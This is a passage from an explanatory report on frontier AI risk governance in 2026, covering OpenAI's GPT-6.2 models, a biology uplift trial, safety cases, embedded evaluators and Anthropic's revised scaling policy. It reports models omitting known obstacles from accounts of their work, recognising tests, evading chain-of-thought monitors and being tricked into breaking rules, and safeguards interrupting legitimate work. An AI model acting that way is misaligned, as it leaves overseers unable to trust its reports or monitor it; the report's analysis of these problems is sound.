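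OpenAI's documentation also records some deterioration. Both models left out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did when reporting on their work. They were also easier to trick into breaking their rules in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. Passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* add that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading people who monitor its chain of thought.

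It is hard to tell what standard OpenAI applied. It had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported on its work, then released a successor that was worse in one aspect of that reporting than the model already on sale. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse still, and the successor may have improved at staying within its authorisation. Outsiders cannot check without a published threshold for either behaviour.

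OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the revision as already under way. In November the company was still rating its models at the framework's High and Critical levels, while supplementing the framework with new requirements for training and internal use.

### Whether the precautions were warranted

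A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist, because the developer has to choose before it knows. Later evidence still helps developers judge whether the trigger for precautions is too sensitive. Astra's hacking abilities were confirmed as Critical within 25 days. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, it would have run the model under weaker controls during that time.

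Testing models for biological risks has been much slower than for cybersecurity risks. A test can show that a model has found a flaw in a real browser without harming anyone, but researchers testing for pathogen risks have to substitute harmless laboratory work, which takes people weeks.

Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of this kind in February 2026, in which 153 novices worked in a biology laboratory with or without help from AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five. A trial this small had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate.

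The results for individual tasks are more informative because more people completed some of them. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes anything from hindering people to helping them greatly. Assuming a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that the models helped and a 13% chance that they more than doubled success.

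Small gains can also compound over a long procedure. Someone who is 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of three successive tasks is about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. The trial did not show such an effect on the whole sequence, but too few people finished to rule one out.

The trial gives some evidence about Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions to take their first biological precautions, because it used models from the same period, mid-2025. Its results make a very large effect on novices seem less likely but leave a moderate one quite possible, so they do not prove either side right.

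Under METR's sample policy, a laboratory study can overturn the presumption that a model is dangerous, but the policy does not specify how small the measured effect must be. A developer whose limit was a doubling of success could not use the trial by Hong and colleagues to drop its safeguards. It would also need a new trial for each generation of models, and by the time Hong and colleagues published their results, the companies had moved on to more capable models.

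The case for the precautions also depends on their drawbacks. Anthropic expected its classifiers to use moderately more computing power and to block a few legitimate questions, which is acceptable even if the danger is unlikely. Astra's precautions had larger drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models used, and reported long delays to its research. It also expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

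These restrictions also hinder some people who are trying to prevent attacks. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. A hospital technician who cannot get help finding a flaw may leave it open for an attacker with another tool, which illustrates Sunstein's objection that precautions can create risks of their own. OpenAI plans to give vetted defenders wider access, which would reduce the harm while keeping the restriction for everyone else.

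### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Unlike a threshold test, which is meant to find out what a model can do, a *safety case* starts from the conclusion the developer wants to reach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain in this way why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy.

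Suppose a developer wants to offer hosted access to a model for a year. Its main claim might be that the service will not give attackers meaningful help with pathogens. It could support this by showing that the model would help them little even without safeguards. Or it could show that its filters stop dangerous requests, that thieves cannot get the weights, and that staff would notice and stop misuse in time. Each claim needs evidence, and a reviewer can look for the weakest one, but none requires the developer to explain how the model works.

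A developer that wants to publish the weights cannot use the second argument, because it depends on hosting. The safety case then depends on the claim that the model adds little, which the pathogen tests failed to establish. Here a safety case and a "cannot rule out" rule lead to the same decision, but the safety case also shows what evidence would change it.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests requiring a safety case before a model exists. Companies could first notify the government of very large training runs, then have to submit a case that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run. Belfield would select runs by the amount of computation they use, since people often learn what a model can do only after training it. The drawback is that a developer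 would have to argue about abilities it can only predict.

OpenAI moved part of the way towards this in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but the company calls these an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models advance. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before it could be released to the public.

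OpenAI's proposal shifts the burden of proof by stopping a training run unless somebody can justify continuing, whereas a threshold rule lets the run continue unless somebody finds a problem. How much that changes depends on who reads the justification. OpenAI says that its internal Safety Advisory Group *may* review these decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees them, so the company still both makes the case for continuing and judges it.

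### Who judges, and what rivals do

There is reason to doubt that a developer will judge its own model strictly. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In November, California sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents of "loss of control" and alleged that OpenAI put growth before safety. These are allegations, and the pauses are some evidence against them, because pausing delayed OpenAI during a close contest with Anthropic.

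Outside evaluators could make developers' self-assessments more credible. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training gave the models a reason to subvert their developers' control, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has already happened in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. The last question looks hardest to answer, given how Astra's chain of thought has developed.

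The evaluators have limited freedom to publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that they lack the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo is allowed to tell readers when a redaction has weakened its case, which METR's reviewers of earlier models could not count on.

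Competition puts pressure on even a sincere developer. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published risk reports, outside review and recommendations for the whole industry, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

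The change follows the same reasoning as the release example with a rival, where holding back alone prevented little of the harm and could even leave the most careless company in the lead. But a pledge that applies only when a company has a comfortable lead is weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Rivals also lose a reason to hold back, because they can no longer count on Anthropic to do so.

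Companies can still slow down without a pledge. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

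Both companies now want rules that would bind their rivals too. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements. Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each new capability threshold. They would base the first threshold mainly on whether people can still monitor the models, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

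OpenAI suggests locating the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's published results come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. A company deciding whether to pause would therefore have to trust its rivals' own measurements.
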